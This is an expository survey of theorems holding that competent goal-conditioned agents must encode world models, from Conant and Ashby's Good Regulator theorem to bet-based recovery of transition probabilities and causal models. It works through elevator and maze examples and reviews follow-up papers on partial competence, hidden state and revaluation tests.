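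A *regulator* is anything that responds to disturbances, as a thermostat responds to the weather. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, considered a regulator that observes the state of a system and responds to it. The state and the response together determine an outcome. They counted a regulator as successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which they measured by entropy. (Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same.)

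To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator picks at random between two responses that lead to different outcomes. The regulator could make the outcome more predictable by always giving the response whose outcome is more common overall. So an optimal regulator's responses to a given state must all lead to the same outcome, and it loses nothing by sticking to one of them. The simplest optimal regulator therefore has one fixed response to each state. Conant and Ashby call it a "model" of the system because the system's state determines the regulator's response.

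This result is much weaker than the title suggests. Alfred Harwood points out in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) that the fixed response can be the same for every state, and a regulator that always does the same thing hardly models anything. Wentworth notes in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that a regulator could also qualify by copying the state it sees. A comment on Wentworth's post gives the example of a city whose streets fill with garbage if nobody acts. Attempts to clean them succeed only sometimes, which makes the outcome less predictable. A regulator that does nothing gets garbage every time, so it meets the theorem's standard of success, which is a predictable outcome.

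Conant and Ashby noted that some optimal regulators are not models, even in their sense of the word, because these regulators are more complicated than necessary. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a broader version of their theorem, in which an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, though those beliefs may be trivial.

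Wentworth fixes this by making the regulator prepare for many possible tasks. The regulator gets some information about the system and must decide what to remember before it learns which task it faces. Suppose a robot checks the elevator each morning, and the result suggests a 0.6 probability that it will work on some days and 0.9 on others. Taking the elevator earns the robot 10 points if it works and none if it doesn't. The robot can forget the result if the alternative is always a guaranteed 3 points, because the elevator is the better choice either way, but it has to remember the result if the alternative might be a guaranteed 7. Wentworth proves that when the possible tasks are varied enough to make every such difference in probability matter, an optimal regulator that remembers as little as possible stores exactly the probabilities of the system's states, given what it has observed.

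### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues also rely on a variety of tasks, but their agent doesn't have to be optimal or economize on memory. They assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the transition probabilities never change and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent observes the full state. Its policy is deterministic, and it takes a goal as an input, along with everything that has happened so far. (Later theorems by Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, and by Nayebi cover agents that act randomly or see only part of the state.)

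The simplest goals are to reach certain states or take certain actions, now, at the next step, or eventually. A tester can string these goals into a sequence, and can also offer several sequences and count completing any one of them as success. The *goal depth*, $n$, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

The agent's competence is described by its *failure rate*, $\delta$, which compares it with the best possible agent:

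$$P(\text{success}) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\, \max_\pi P(\text{success under } \pi).$$

For example, if the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a failure rate of $\delta = 0.25$ must achieve it with probability at least 0.6. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard, relative to the best possible agent, for every goal up to depth $n$. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices then determine every transition probability in the environment, to an accuracy that depends on $n$ and $\delta$.

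### How a bet reveals a probability

The proof uses goals that work like bets. For example, the elevator used by the delivery robot from the first section works with probability 0.8, and we assume the robot can always get back to the hall. The tester gives the robot the goal of either turning left now and then having the elevator work at most 7 times in the next 10 rides, or turning right now and then having it work more than 7 times. The robot can't control whether the elevator works, so it can only pick the better bet with its first action and then complete the rides.

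The tester repeats the question with other thresholds in place of 7:

| Threshold $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes | Chance of more than $k$ successes | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | More than 7 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 8 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | At most 9 |

A perfect agent switches bets at 8, so the tester divides by 10 and estimates the elevator's chance of working at 0.8. The estimate is exact here by luck, since any true chance between about 0.74 and 0.84 would produce the same switch. With 100 rides, a switch at 80 would put the chance between 0.794 and 0.804. The tester only needs to see the robot's first action each time, not the rides themselves.

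An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong threshold, but only one close to the right one. Suppose the failure rate is 0.5, so the robot must have at least half the best possible chance of success. At a threshold of 8, it can make the wrong bet, because that bet's chance of success is 0.38, more than half of the right bet's 0.62. At 7 it cannot, because 0.32 is slightly less than half of 0.68, and at 9 the wrong bet is far worse. The robot must therefore switch at 8 or 9, and the tester's estimate is 0.8 or 0.9.

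### How accurate the model must be

In general, let the transition have probability $P$ and let the goal involve $m$ attempts. The failure rate keeps the switching point $k^*$ out of the extreme tails of the distribution of successes: the chance of at most $k^*$ successes and the chance of at least $k^*$ must both be at least $(1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$. A standard result, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, then limits how far $k^*$ can be from the expected number of successes, $mP$:

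$$|k^* - mP| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{mP(1-P)}{1-\delta}}.$$

Dividing by $m$ gives the error in the estimate $\hat P = k^*/m$. Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one for taking the action in the right state and one for the result, and the opening bet uses another. The depth is therefore $n = 2m+1$, which gives the theorem's bound:

$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with probability 0.5, the bound has these values:

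| Goal depth $n$ | $\delta = 0$ | $\delta = 0.5$ | $\delta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 5,001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

At depth 2 the bound is useless, because any estimate between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of 0.5. It becomes informative at depth 51, which allows 25 attempts, but it is loose for very good agents. A perfect agent's switching point is within one success of the expected number, so its actual error at depth 51 is at most 0.04.

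Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must encode fairly accurate probabilities if it maintains that rate on deep enough goals. Over hundreds of attempts, the number of successes is almost always close to its expected value, so an agent that makes badly wrong bets would almost always lose them and exceed even that failure rate.

But a real agent's failure rate is likely to rise with depth. Suppose a robot makes sensible bets but abandons the task on 1 percent of rides. It completes 25 rides with probability 0.78, but 250 rides with probability 0.08. For a transition with probability 0.5, the error bound for this robot falls to about 0.08 at 100 rides and then rises. The tester's estimates might keep improving, because they depend only on the opening bets, but the theorem no longer guarantees that they will.

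### How many goals are needed?

The theorem assumes competence on every goal up to depth $n$, and there are far too many to test. Over 25 rides, the elevator's successes and failures can form $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, different sequences. Any set of these sequences can serve as a goal, so this one transition yields about $2^{34{,}000{,}000}$ goals. Cifuentes notes that the total grows doubly exponentially with depth.

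The proof uses only the bets. According to Nayebi, their number is on the order of $n|A||S|^2$, where $n$ is the number of attempts per bet, $|A|$ the number of actions and $|S|$ the number of states, because every combination of state, action and next state requires its own series of thresholds. With 20 states, 5 actions and 25 attempts per bet, there are 2,000 combinations and about 50,000 bets. A tester who halves the range of thresholds each time needs only about 5 bets per combination, or 10,000 in all. This is feasible for a small simulated environment. The corridor with 1,000 pictures, from the third section, has 10,000 states and 4 actions, and would require about ten billion bets, or two billion with halving.

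### An experiment with agents that plan

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state, so a possible outcome had an average probability of at least 0.2. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random actions, with ten agents for each amount of data.

The researchers used a simpler kind of bet, which compares a run of successes with a run of failures. In the elevator example, ten successes in a row have a probability of 0.107, which is lower than the probability of one failure (0.2) but higher than that of two failures in a row (0.04). A robot that bets on the more likely run therefore switches from failures to successes when the run of failures grows from one to two. The tester takes the midpoint, 1.5, and solves $P^{10} = (1-P)^{1.5}$ to estimate the probability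 of success as 0.79.

The average errors in the recovered probabilities were:

| Maximum goal depth in the test | 500 steps of training | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Agents with more training could handle deeper goals. For each agent, the researchers recorded the greatest depth at which its average failure rate was at most 0.04. The error fell roughly as one over the square root of this depth, as in the theorem's bound. It did so even though every agent failed some goals completely, which made the worst-case failure rate 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing at that rate.

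The experiment provides less evidence about agents that were not built to use a model, because the agents it tested learned an explicit transition model and planned with it, so they certainly had a model to recover. After 10,000 steps, an agent had seen each state-action pair about 100 times on average, and an estimate of a 0.2 probability from 100 observations is typically off by about 0.03. The method's remaining error was about the same size, which suggests that it recovered the agents' own models almost perfectly, including their mistakes.

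Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent's choices are good according to its own model, whether or not that model is true, the same method recovers the model with the same error bound. They contrast their main theorem, which assumes that the agent actually succeeds, with older theorems in decision theory, such as Leonard Savage's, which assign beliefs and preferences to anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways. The older theorems can explain a person's choices without showing that any of the person's beliefs are true.

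### Why short-sighted agents are an exception

The theorem gives only a trivial bound at depth 1, so Richens and colleagues proved a separate result about *myopic* agents, which pursue only goals that they must achieve at the next step. For any set of next states, an optimal myopic agent chooses the action most likely to lead there, but its choices provably put no limits on any single transition probability.

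For example, if all actions in an environment have the same effects, any choice the agent makes is optimal. This is true whatever those effects are. The elevator could have any chance from 0 to 1 of leading to the office, as long as the stairs have the same chance.

The argument holds even without exact ties. Suppose that on 99 percent of steps all actions have the same effects, and on the other 1 percent the real rules apply. The best action for every goal is then the same as in the real environment, but the elevator's chance of reaching the office can still be anything from 0.008 to 0.998. A myopic agent's choices show that the elevator is at least as likely as the stairs to lead to the office, but not how likely either one is.

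In the previous section, a one-step choice between the elevator and a sure 4 points did rule out many models, because the tester knew what the sure option was worth. In an environment where all actions have the same effects, no option can have known odds that stay fixed while the elevator's odds vary. If the tester installs a machine that takes the robot to the office with a probability the tester sets, varying that probability narrows down the elevator's odds, as varying the sure payoff did, even though every goal is still a single step.

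Deeper goals don't need a machine because they compare the elevator's chance of working with its chance of failing. Even a bet on a single ride shows whether that chance of working is above one half. The bet requires a goal of depth 3, because the robot has to commit before the ride. So the result about myopic agents applies to tests in which every option has unknown odds, and it doesn't show that one-step decisions never require accurate probabilities.

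### Why value-equivalent models are not a counterexample

A value-equivalent model can be wrong about every transition and still lead to perfect plans. This is consistent with a theorem that good agents must encode accurate transition probabilities, because the two results assume different task families.

The faulty elevator from earlier goes to floor 1 or floor 2 with equal probability, but the robot's model has it always going to floor 3. With the original payoffs, this robot correctly values a ride at 5 points. The robot must now bet on whether the elevator will stop at floor 1 at least once in 10 rides. In its model, the elevator never goes to floor 1, so it bets that the elevator won't stop there. It wins with probability $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001, while the other bet would have won with probability 0.999.

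The bets make every transition matter to some decision, because for each one there is a goal whose best first action depends on how often that transition occurs. In the terms of Grimm and colleagues, counting arrivals at each floor in turn is like testing the model on a full set of independent payoffs, which only a model with the true probabilities can pass. One fixed reward places far fewer conditions on the model, and MuZero's training used one reward in each game. The theorem doesn't apply to the original MuZero, because it doesn't take goals as an input.

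The bets may not be a reasonable standard for general competence. An agent that walks down the corridor to any position on request is useful, even if it can't predict which of the 1,000 pictures will come up next. By the theorem's standard, this agent is incompetent because some of the goals are about the pictures. Richens and colleagues call the goals simple, and each bet is easy to state, but few people would ask a delivery robot to make the elevator fail a certain number of times.

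### What an agent may still not know

Even an agent that meets the theorem's conditions may know little about rare events. In a bet with 25 attempts, a perfect agent treats any transition with a probability below about 2.7 percent as if it were impossible, because zero occurrences is then more likely than one or more. The tester needs at least 69 attempts, or a goal depth of 139, to distinguish a 1 percent chance from an impossibility this way. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited depth or imperfect performance need not learn every rare transition, which matters if the rare transition is an accident.

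The theorem leaves open whether the agent plans with the information in its policy and what it knows about causes. Suppose that each morning the hall light and the elevator are either both on, with probability 0.8, or both off. The transition probabilities are the same whether the light's circuit powers the elevator or the elevator's controller switches on the light. An agent can therefore plan perfectly for every goal in this environment without knowing which is the cause, as long as nobody interferes with the wiring.

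### When the environment changes

Now suppose someone switches off the light. If the light's circuit powers the elevator, the elevator stops working. If not, it still works with probability 0.8. A robot that has to choose between the elevator and the stairs now needs to know the causal relation.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a general result about such changes. Their agent makes one decision based on what it observes, and its payoff depends on the decision and the state of the environment. The goal stays fixed while the environment changes. Each change is local, meaning it sets a variable to a new value or alters it by a rule that ignores all other variables. The tester can also pick among several changes at random, and the agent is told the changes and their probabilities.

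In the example, suppose a working elevator is worth 10 points, a broken one 0, and the stairs 5. The tester tells the robot that someone will turn off the light with probability $q$, and the robot must choose before it sees whether the light is on. If the light powers the elevator, the elevator is worth $10 \times 0.8 \times (1-q)$ points, and the robot should switch to the stairs when $q$ exceeds 0.375. If the light has no effect on the elevator, the robot should never switch. The tester can infer both the causal relation and the 0.8 from the switching point, much as with the switch between bets.

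Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent decides optimally under all such changes, its decisions determine the full causal model of everything that influences its payoff. If the agent incurs small losses, its decisions determine an approximate model. The errors in this model grow in proportion to the losses, and it may leave out weak causal relations. Conversely, an agent with an approximate causal model has enough information to adapt to these changes with small losses.

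The result applies to almost all decision problems of this kind. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable changes the spread of the payoff but not its average. The result also requires that the agent's decision not affect the parts of the environment that determine its payoff. This restriction is more serious because it excludes most reinforcement learning problems, though Richens and Everitt expected that the proof could be extended to them.

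Changes to the environment can expose errors that a fixed reward would hide. Suppose a technician rewires the faulty elevator so that it stops at floor 1 whenever it would have gone to floor 3. The elevator never went to floor 3 anyway, so a ride is still worth 5 points. But the robot with the "always floor 3" model now expects to end up at floor 1, which is worth nothing, so it takes a sure 4 points instead.

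Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment, because it also requires knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other. This is true of the variables that influence the payoff, but the 2024 theorem does not show that an agent must know anything about other variables. If the pictures in the corridor affect neither the robot's movement nor its reward, the robot can adapt to every change in its surroundings without being able to predict any of the pictures.

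## What can be concluded from competence at only some goals?

The theorem in the previous section, which also appears in *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), assumes an agent competent at every goal up to some depth. Real agents are good at some goals and bad at others. Four papers from 2026 examine what a tester can infer under weaker assumptions. All four use bets like the one on whether at most 7 or more than 7 out of 10 elevator rides succeed.

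| Paper | What the agent must do well | What it may do badly | What a tester can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Every bet in a series about one transition | Everything else | The probability of that transition |
| Khetarpal and colleagues | Most tasks that use a certain set of actions | Other actions, and a small share of the tasks | The results of those actions |
| Nayebi, full state visible | Bets about all transitions, on average | Some of the bets | All transition probabilities, with a small average error |
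| Nayebi, state partly hidden | Bets about future observations, on average | Some of the bets | Which observations are likelier or, with adjustable odds, how likely they are |
| Cifuentes | Every goal up to some depth, with a failure rate below one half | Nothing entirely, but it may act at random and see only part of the state | All transition probabilities |

In every row, the tester recovers only what the bets were about. Nayebi concludes more generally that a competent agent must have the predictive information that its tasks test, and that different task families require different information.

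Levine asks whose variables a recovered model is expressed in. In all four papers, the tester also chooses these variables, by naming the states or events that the agent bets on.

### Certifying one transition

An imperfect agent can't keep its failure rate within any fixed limit at every depth. Lu and colleagues prove this for deterministic agents that choose each action from the present state and the goal alone. For example, suppose a robot achieves some goal 90 percent as often as the best possible agent. If it has to achieve the goal 22 times, returning to the start each time, it succeeds at most $0.9^{22} \approx 0.098$ times as often as the best agent, so its failure rate exceeds 0.9. A guarantee up to a fixed depth is still possible, but it can only be as good as the agent's performance on its worst goal.

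They therefore study one transition at a time, using goals whose best achievable chance of success depends only on that transition. In each bet, the delivery robot can turn left and commit to exactly $r$ working rides out of 10, or turn right and commit to exactly $r+1$. The elevator works with probability 0.8, so the chances of exactly 7, 8 and 9 working rides are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.27, and a perfect robot prefers 8 to both 7 and 9. From these two choices, the tester can infer that the elevator's chance of working is between 8/11 and 9/11, and takes the midpoint, 0.77, as the estimate.

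If an agent with failure rate $\delta$ makes such bets on $n$ attempts, the error of the estimate is at most

$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-2\delta}\left(\frac{1}{2(n+1)} + \delta\, P(1-P)\right).$$

The failure rate must be below 0.5, and the goal depth is $2n+1$. For $P = 0.5$ and $n = 50$, the bound is about 0.01 when $\delta = 0$ and 0.04 when $\delta = 0.1$. With the same 50 attempts, the bound from the previous section is about 0.07 in both cases.

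The advantage disappears if an imperfect agent makes many more attempts. With $\delta = 0.1$, the new bound never falls below 0.03, while the older one keeps shrinking and becomes tighter at around 250 attempts. The new bound stops shrinking because neighboring exact numbers of successes are almost equally likely. If the elevator works half the time, exactly 511 successes in 1,000 rides are 96 percent as likely as exactly 510, so an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 may pick either. But "more than 510" is only about a third as likely as "at most 510", so the same agent must pick "at most 510".

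### What a certificate requires

A tester has to know a transition's true probability to decide whether the transition is *certified*. The algorithms that Lu and colleagues list take this number as an input and certify the transition if the number lies within the range that the agent's bets imply. (The algorithm for transitions that always or never happen returns the true value it was given.) The procedure can therefore reveal something about the agent, if the tester has a simulator or good enough records to supply the true probability, but nothing new about the environment. The bound itself doesn't depend on the true probability, so if a tester had other grounds for believing that the agent bets well on a transition, the bets alone would give the estimate. Lu and colleagues leave finding such grounds in behavior to future work.

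The goals must also isolate a single transition. The elevator bets do this because the robot can always get back to the hall and has unlimited time. If it had to complete its ten rides within an hour, its chance of success would also depend on how quickly it could return, and therefore on the stairs. The restriction is severe because success at most useful tasks depends on several transitions. Buying something online takes several steps, for example, so even a very high success rate on purchases would not meet the theorem's conditions for any one step.

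The researchers tested the method on ten agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent built a model from 4,000 random steps and planned with it. The share of transitions that passed depended heavily on how strict the test was:

| Failure rate allowed | 25 attempts | 100 attempts | 400 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26% | 7% | 3% |
| 0.10 | 46% | 29% | 25% |

An agent can know a transition well enough for most purposes and still fail the strict tests, so the small number of transitions that passed doesn't show that the agents knew little about the rest. The agents had seen each state-action pair about 40 times, so their estimate of a probability near 0.5 would typically be off by about 0.08. With 100 attempts and an allowed failure rate of 0.01, passing requires an error of less than 0.01.

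The estimates for certified transitions were much more accurate than those for uncertified ones, but this was almost guaranteed because the filter had removed transitions on which the agent's bets disagreed with the truth. A better test is whether certificates predict success at something else. In a maze with 625 cells, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door where the agent's transitions were certified, and a pen and paper where they were not. The agent took a nearly optimal path to the key and the door, but it ran into walls and got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. This result is encouraging, but it is a single demonstration, and the researchers already knew which transitions were certified when they chose the locations.

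One set of results is hard to reconcile with the theorem. In an Atari-based environment with 100 states and an allowed failure rate of 0.01, the average error rose from 0.028 with 10 attempts to 0.053 with 100 attempts. The theorem limits the error of a certified transition to about 0.008 with 100 attempts. Lu and colleagues describe these results as supporting their main claims and don't explain the discrepancy.

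### Actions that do what the agent intends

Khetarpal and colleagues restrict their claim to certain actions. They call an action *afforded* in a state if it reliably has its intended result there. For a robot arm, picking up a block is afforded when nothing is on top of it, but not when another block is in the way. Picking up an uncovered block works in almost any task, while placing one block inside another works only in tasks that include a hollow block of the right size.

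Their theorem concerns a deterministic agent that does well on most tasks it can attempt with its afforded actions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent's chance of success on a task must be within $\zeta$ of the best achievable. Such an agent's choices encode a model of what the afforded actions do, but they need not encode the effects of other actions, such as the arm pulling a block from the bottom of a stack.

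The guarantee is probabilistic because exceptions are possible. With $\zeta$ and $\delta$ both at 0.1 and 500 attempts per bet, the estimate of a transition probability is off by more than 0.045 with probability at most 1.5 percent. With 50 attempts, the error bound at the same confidence level is 0.28.

The proof assumes that the agent's failures on different tasks are independent, which is hard to accept. Suppose a robot estimates that the elevator works 60 percent of the time, when the true figure is 80 percent. In bets on 50 rides, it will predict 30 successes instead of 40, so it will choose wrongly at every threshold from 30 to 39. These ten failures have a single cause. If they were independent and each had probability 0.1, all ten would occur together once in ten billion times. The assumption therefore treats the most natural kind of modeling error as almost impossible.

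The paper's robotics experiments test whether a planner searches more efficiently when a language model first lists the feasible moves, as in the three-block task described earlier. The advantage persisted with more blocks. Over four runs, the planner with the partial model earned an average reward of 1.56 with five blocks, compared with 0.79 for the full model. With seven blocks the averages were 0.21 and −0.84, though the partial model's reward varied widely between runs. The partial model didn't reduce the number of calls to the language model, because the planner also needed calls to list the feasible moves. In the three-block task it made 43 calls on average, compared with 40 for the full model, but it needed only 16 when a program supplied a correct list of moves. These results are evidence that partial models are useful for planning, but they don't test the theorem, so they leave open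 whether a tester can recover a partial model from a robot's choices.

### Agents that are good on average

A tester can usually measure an agent's average performance but not its worst. Nayebi therefore assumes only that an agent's regret is low on average over a set of bets. Nayebi also allows the agent to randomize its choices, as many trained agents do.

The argument starts from a single bet. Suppose the robot bets on whether the elevator will work on its next ride. The right bet wins with probability 0.8 and the wrong one with probability 0.2. If the robot makes the wrong bet with probability $w$, it wins with probability $0.8 - 0.6w$, which falls short of the best possible by a fraction $0.75w$. A regret of 0.03 therefore means that the robot makes the wrong bet only 4 percent of the time. In general, if the better side of a bet wins with probability $\tfrac12 + m$, the regret is

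$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

We can learn very little from regret when the bet is close to even. If the better side wins with probability 0.51, a robot with a regret of 0.03 could be choosing the wrong side 76 percent of the time.

To estimate a transition probability, the tester uses the same thresholds as before, but records how often the agent chooses "more than $k$" at each one. Suppose the robot always chooses it for thresholds from 0 to 6, chooses it with probability 0.6 at 7 and 0.3 at 8, and never chooses it above that. These probabilities add up to 7.9. The tester subtracts one half and divides by the 10 rides to get an estimate of 0.74. The bets are nearly even close to the switching point, so the robot's choices there may be almost arbitrary, but there are few such thresholds. At all the others, the robot must choose correctly most of the time to keep its regret low.

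The resulting bound on the average error, for one convenient choice of the cutoff between close and lopsided bets, is

$$\frac{1.73}{\sqrt{n}} + 1.5\,\bar\delta,$$

plus a term that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Here $\bar\delta$ is the average regret. With 100 attempts per bet and an average regret of 0.02, the first two terms come to 0.20, most of it from the limited number of attempts. Nayebi notes that the inequality behind the first term can be loose when $n$ is small.

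A low average regret can also hide a serious mistake. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a robot that loses every bet about one of the 2,000 possible transitions and makes the best bet about all the others has an average regret of at most 0.0005. If that transition is a fall down the elevator shaft, the tester would want to examine it separately, as Lu and colleagues do.

Cifuentes also allows random choices but still requires the agent to do well on every goal. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent could otherwise pass by guessing. An agent that tosses a coin between "at most $k$" and "more than $k$" wins half the time if it then carries out the rides properly. Since no agent's chance of winning can exceed 1, the coin-tosser's failure rate on these bets is at most one half, even though its choices contain no information about the elevator. For a failure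 rate of 0.1, a probability of 0.5 and 50 attempts, Cifuentes's error bound is 0.12. At a failure rate of 0.4, it rises to 0.18.

Cifuentes also shows that a deterministic agent need only be competent at goals that offer a choice between two sequences, such as the runs of successes and failures in Richens and colleagues' experiment. The error shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$, faster than in the original theorem. Although a tester can see which run the agent tries for, the agent will hardly ever succeed, because long runs are extremely rare. For example, an elevator that works 80 percent of the time will complete 50 rides in a row about once in 70,000 tries.

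### What would have happened otherwise

Even perfect bets can't distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same odds. Suppose a door has two buttons, and each opens it half the time. A hidden coin toss on each attempt might decide whether the door will open, whichever button the robot presses, or it might decide which of the two buttons will work. Every bet about future attempts has the same odds in both cases.

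Now suppose the robot presses the left button and the door opens. Would it have opened if the robot had pressed the right one? If the coin determines whether the door opens, whichever button is pressed, then it would have. If the coin determines which button works, the door would have stayed shut. Nayebi uses an example like this to prove that knowing every transition probability exactly isn't enough to answer such *counterfactual* questions. The exception is an environment without chance, where the transition function gives the result of every action with certainty. An agent can therefore do well on every bet described so far without knowing whether a different action would have prevented a particular accident.

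### When part of the state is hidden

Suppose a technician may have repaired a broken elevator overnight. If so, it works on every ride, and if not, it never works. The robot can't tell which until it tries the elevator. The chance of a repair is 0.6 in one building and 0.9 in another.

The best even-odds bet in both buildings is that the elevator will work. When each ride was a separate draw, the tester could learn more by asking about the number of successes in many rides. That no longer helps, because the rides all succeed or all fail together, so "more than 7 successes in 10" has the same chance as a success on the first ride. The environments Nayebi built to show the limits of even-odds bets work in this way. The bets show which outcome is more likely, but not by how much.

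The solution is to vary the odds. In a *threshold bet*, the agent chooses between the uncertain event and a lottery with a known chance of winning, which the tester can set as with the machine in the previous section. If the tester offers ten lotteries, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, a perfect robot in the first building prefers the elevator to the six lotteries with chances below 0.6. In the second building, it prefers the elevator to nine of them. The tester divides each count by ten and gets 0.6 and 0.9.

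For $K$ evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of $\bar\delta$, Nayebi proves that the average squared error is at most

$$2\bar\delta + \frac{1}{4K^2}.$$

With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error (the square root of this quantity) is at most 0.05. But an average regret of 0.01 raises the limit to 0.15, and adding more lotteries cannot bring it below 0.14. An agent loses little by choosing a lottery with a chance of 0.55 over an event with a chance of 0.6, so even a small average regret allows many such mistakes.

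A tester can use threshold bets to recover the agent's predictions of what it will observe, one event at a time. If those predictions change linearly as new observations come in, and the tester can examine the agent after suitably varied histories, the bets also determine the rules for updating the predictions.

An agent that can't see the whole state may have to remember what it saw earlier, and regret can show whether it does. Suppose the robot tests the elevator each morning. After a good test the elevator will work with probability 0.9, and after a bad one with probability 0.1. By noon the robot is in the same hall with the same view, whatever the result. If its memory merges the two histories, it must bet the same way after both. If good and bad tests are equally common, it will make the worse bet half the time. The worse bet wins with probability 0.1 instead of 0.9, so the average regret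 on these bets is 0.44.

If such bets make up a tenth of an evaluation, a robot that merges the two histories has an overall regret of at least 0.044. A tester who measures a lower figure can conclude that the robot's memory differs between the two histories. But if the tests had left the elevator's chances at 0.9 and 0.6, the same even-odds bet would be better after either history, and merging them would add no regret.

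Nayebi extends this result to pairs of agents. If two agents have vanishing regret on the same bets, and neither remembers any distinction that the bets don't require, their memories must sort histories into the same groups. Real agents may well remember more than they need, so the result does not imply that two agents with the same scores have the same memory.

### Can a tester recover what the agent never sees?

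Nayebi and Cifuentes seem to disagree about whether a tester can recover hidden transition probabilities under partial observability. Nayebi says low regret isn't enough in general, because different hidden processes can produce the same observations. Cifuentes proves that a tester can recover them, with the same error bound as when the agent sees everything.

Cifuentes and Nayebi reach different conclusions because they use different goals. Suppose the elevator sometimes runs on a spare motor, and the ride feels exactly the same to the robot. Cifuentes allows the tester to set a goal that works as a bet. The robot succeeds if it turns left now and the spare motor runs on at most 3 of the next 10 rides, or if it turns right now and the spare motor runs on more than 3. To choose well, the robot must know how often the spare motor runs, though it may win the bet without ever finding out. Nayebi's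 bets under partial observability are all about observations, so none of them depend on which motor runs.

Cifuentes's proof works even for an agent that observes nothing. After placing its bet, such an agent can wander at random and, with unlimited time, will complete the required attempts. Its chance of winning then depends only on the transition in question. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result may fail if the agent also has to be fast, since wandering would no longer be the best strategy. He also points out, as the other paper does, that when goals refer only to observations, an agent may be optimal without knowing the hidden probabilities.

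Whether Cifuentes's theorem applies to a real agent depends on where the agent could have learned the hidden facts. If nothing the robot observes depends on which motor is running, it can't learn from experience alone how often the spare one runs. It could meet the theorem's standard only by luck, or if someone had given it the information, for instance by rewarding it during training according to which motor ran. The tester also needs access to the hidden state to score the bets. A researcher who built the simulator has that access, but someone testing a robot in an ordinary building may not.

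## What do tests that change the reward or the environment show?

A tester who can't offer an agent thousands of bets can instead change one reward or transition in a task the agent has already learned. Psychologists call this kind of test *revaluation*. The agent discovers the change only in the place where it happened, then returns to the usual starting point and makes a choice. It hasn't traveled from the start to the changed place since the change, so it can't have learned the right choice by trial and error. To choose correctly, it has to combine what it discovered with what it already knew about the way there.

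### Four agents in one maze

Suppose a robot stands at the entrance of a maze with three doors. The left door leads to room A, the middle one to room B and the right one to room C. Each room has one exit, which leads to box 1 from room A, box 2 from room B and box 3 from room C. Reaching box 1 earns 10 points, and the other boxes are empty. With a discount factor of 0.9, the left door is worth 9 points and the other doors are worth 0.

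In the reward test, the tester moves the 10 points from box 1 to box 3 and puts the robot in each box so that it can discover the change. The right door is now best. In the transition test, the points stay in box 1, but the tester swaps the exits of rooms A and B and puts the robot in both rooms to try the exits. The middle door is now best.

A robot that stores only the rule "take the left door" goes left in both tests. A robot with a full transition model passes both, because it can link what it has just learned to what it knows about the doors.

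Between these two is the *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993. A robot of this kind stores how often it expects to visit each place after each choice, with later visits counting for less:

$$M(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}(s_{t+1} = s') \;\Big|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big].$$

For the left door, the entries are 1 for room A and 0.9 for box 1. To value a door, the robot multiplies each entry by the reward in that place and adds the results. In the reward test, it learns that box 3 now holds 10 points, so the right door is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ and it goes right. In the transition test, it learns in room A that this room now leads to box 2, and corrects the entries for room A. But it corrects the entries for the left door only after going through that door, so they still show 0.9 visits to box 1 and the robot goes left.

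The fourth robot plans with a value-equivalent model fitted to the old reward. Under that reward, boxes 2 and 3 were both empty, so the model could treat them as a single "empty box" and still give every policy its true value. When the points move to box 3, this robot can't tell whether the middle or the right door leads to them. In the transition test, the old reward still applies, and the robot passes if its model distinguishes rooms B and C. If the model has merged them too, the robot has to guess.

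| What the robot stores | Points move to box 3 (right door is best) | Rooms A and B swap exits (middle door is best) |
|---|---|---|
| A policy | Left | Left |
| A successor representation | Right | Left |
| A value-equivalent model for the old reward | Middle or right, by luck | Middle, if the model separates rooms B and C |
| A full transition model | Right | Middle |

A robot can therefore pass the reward test without a one-step model. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) simulated several such agents in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*. An agent that failed a test failed it under every setting they tried, including different learning rates.

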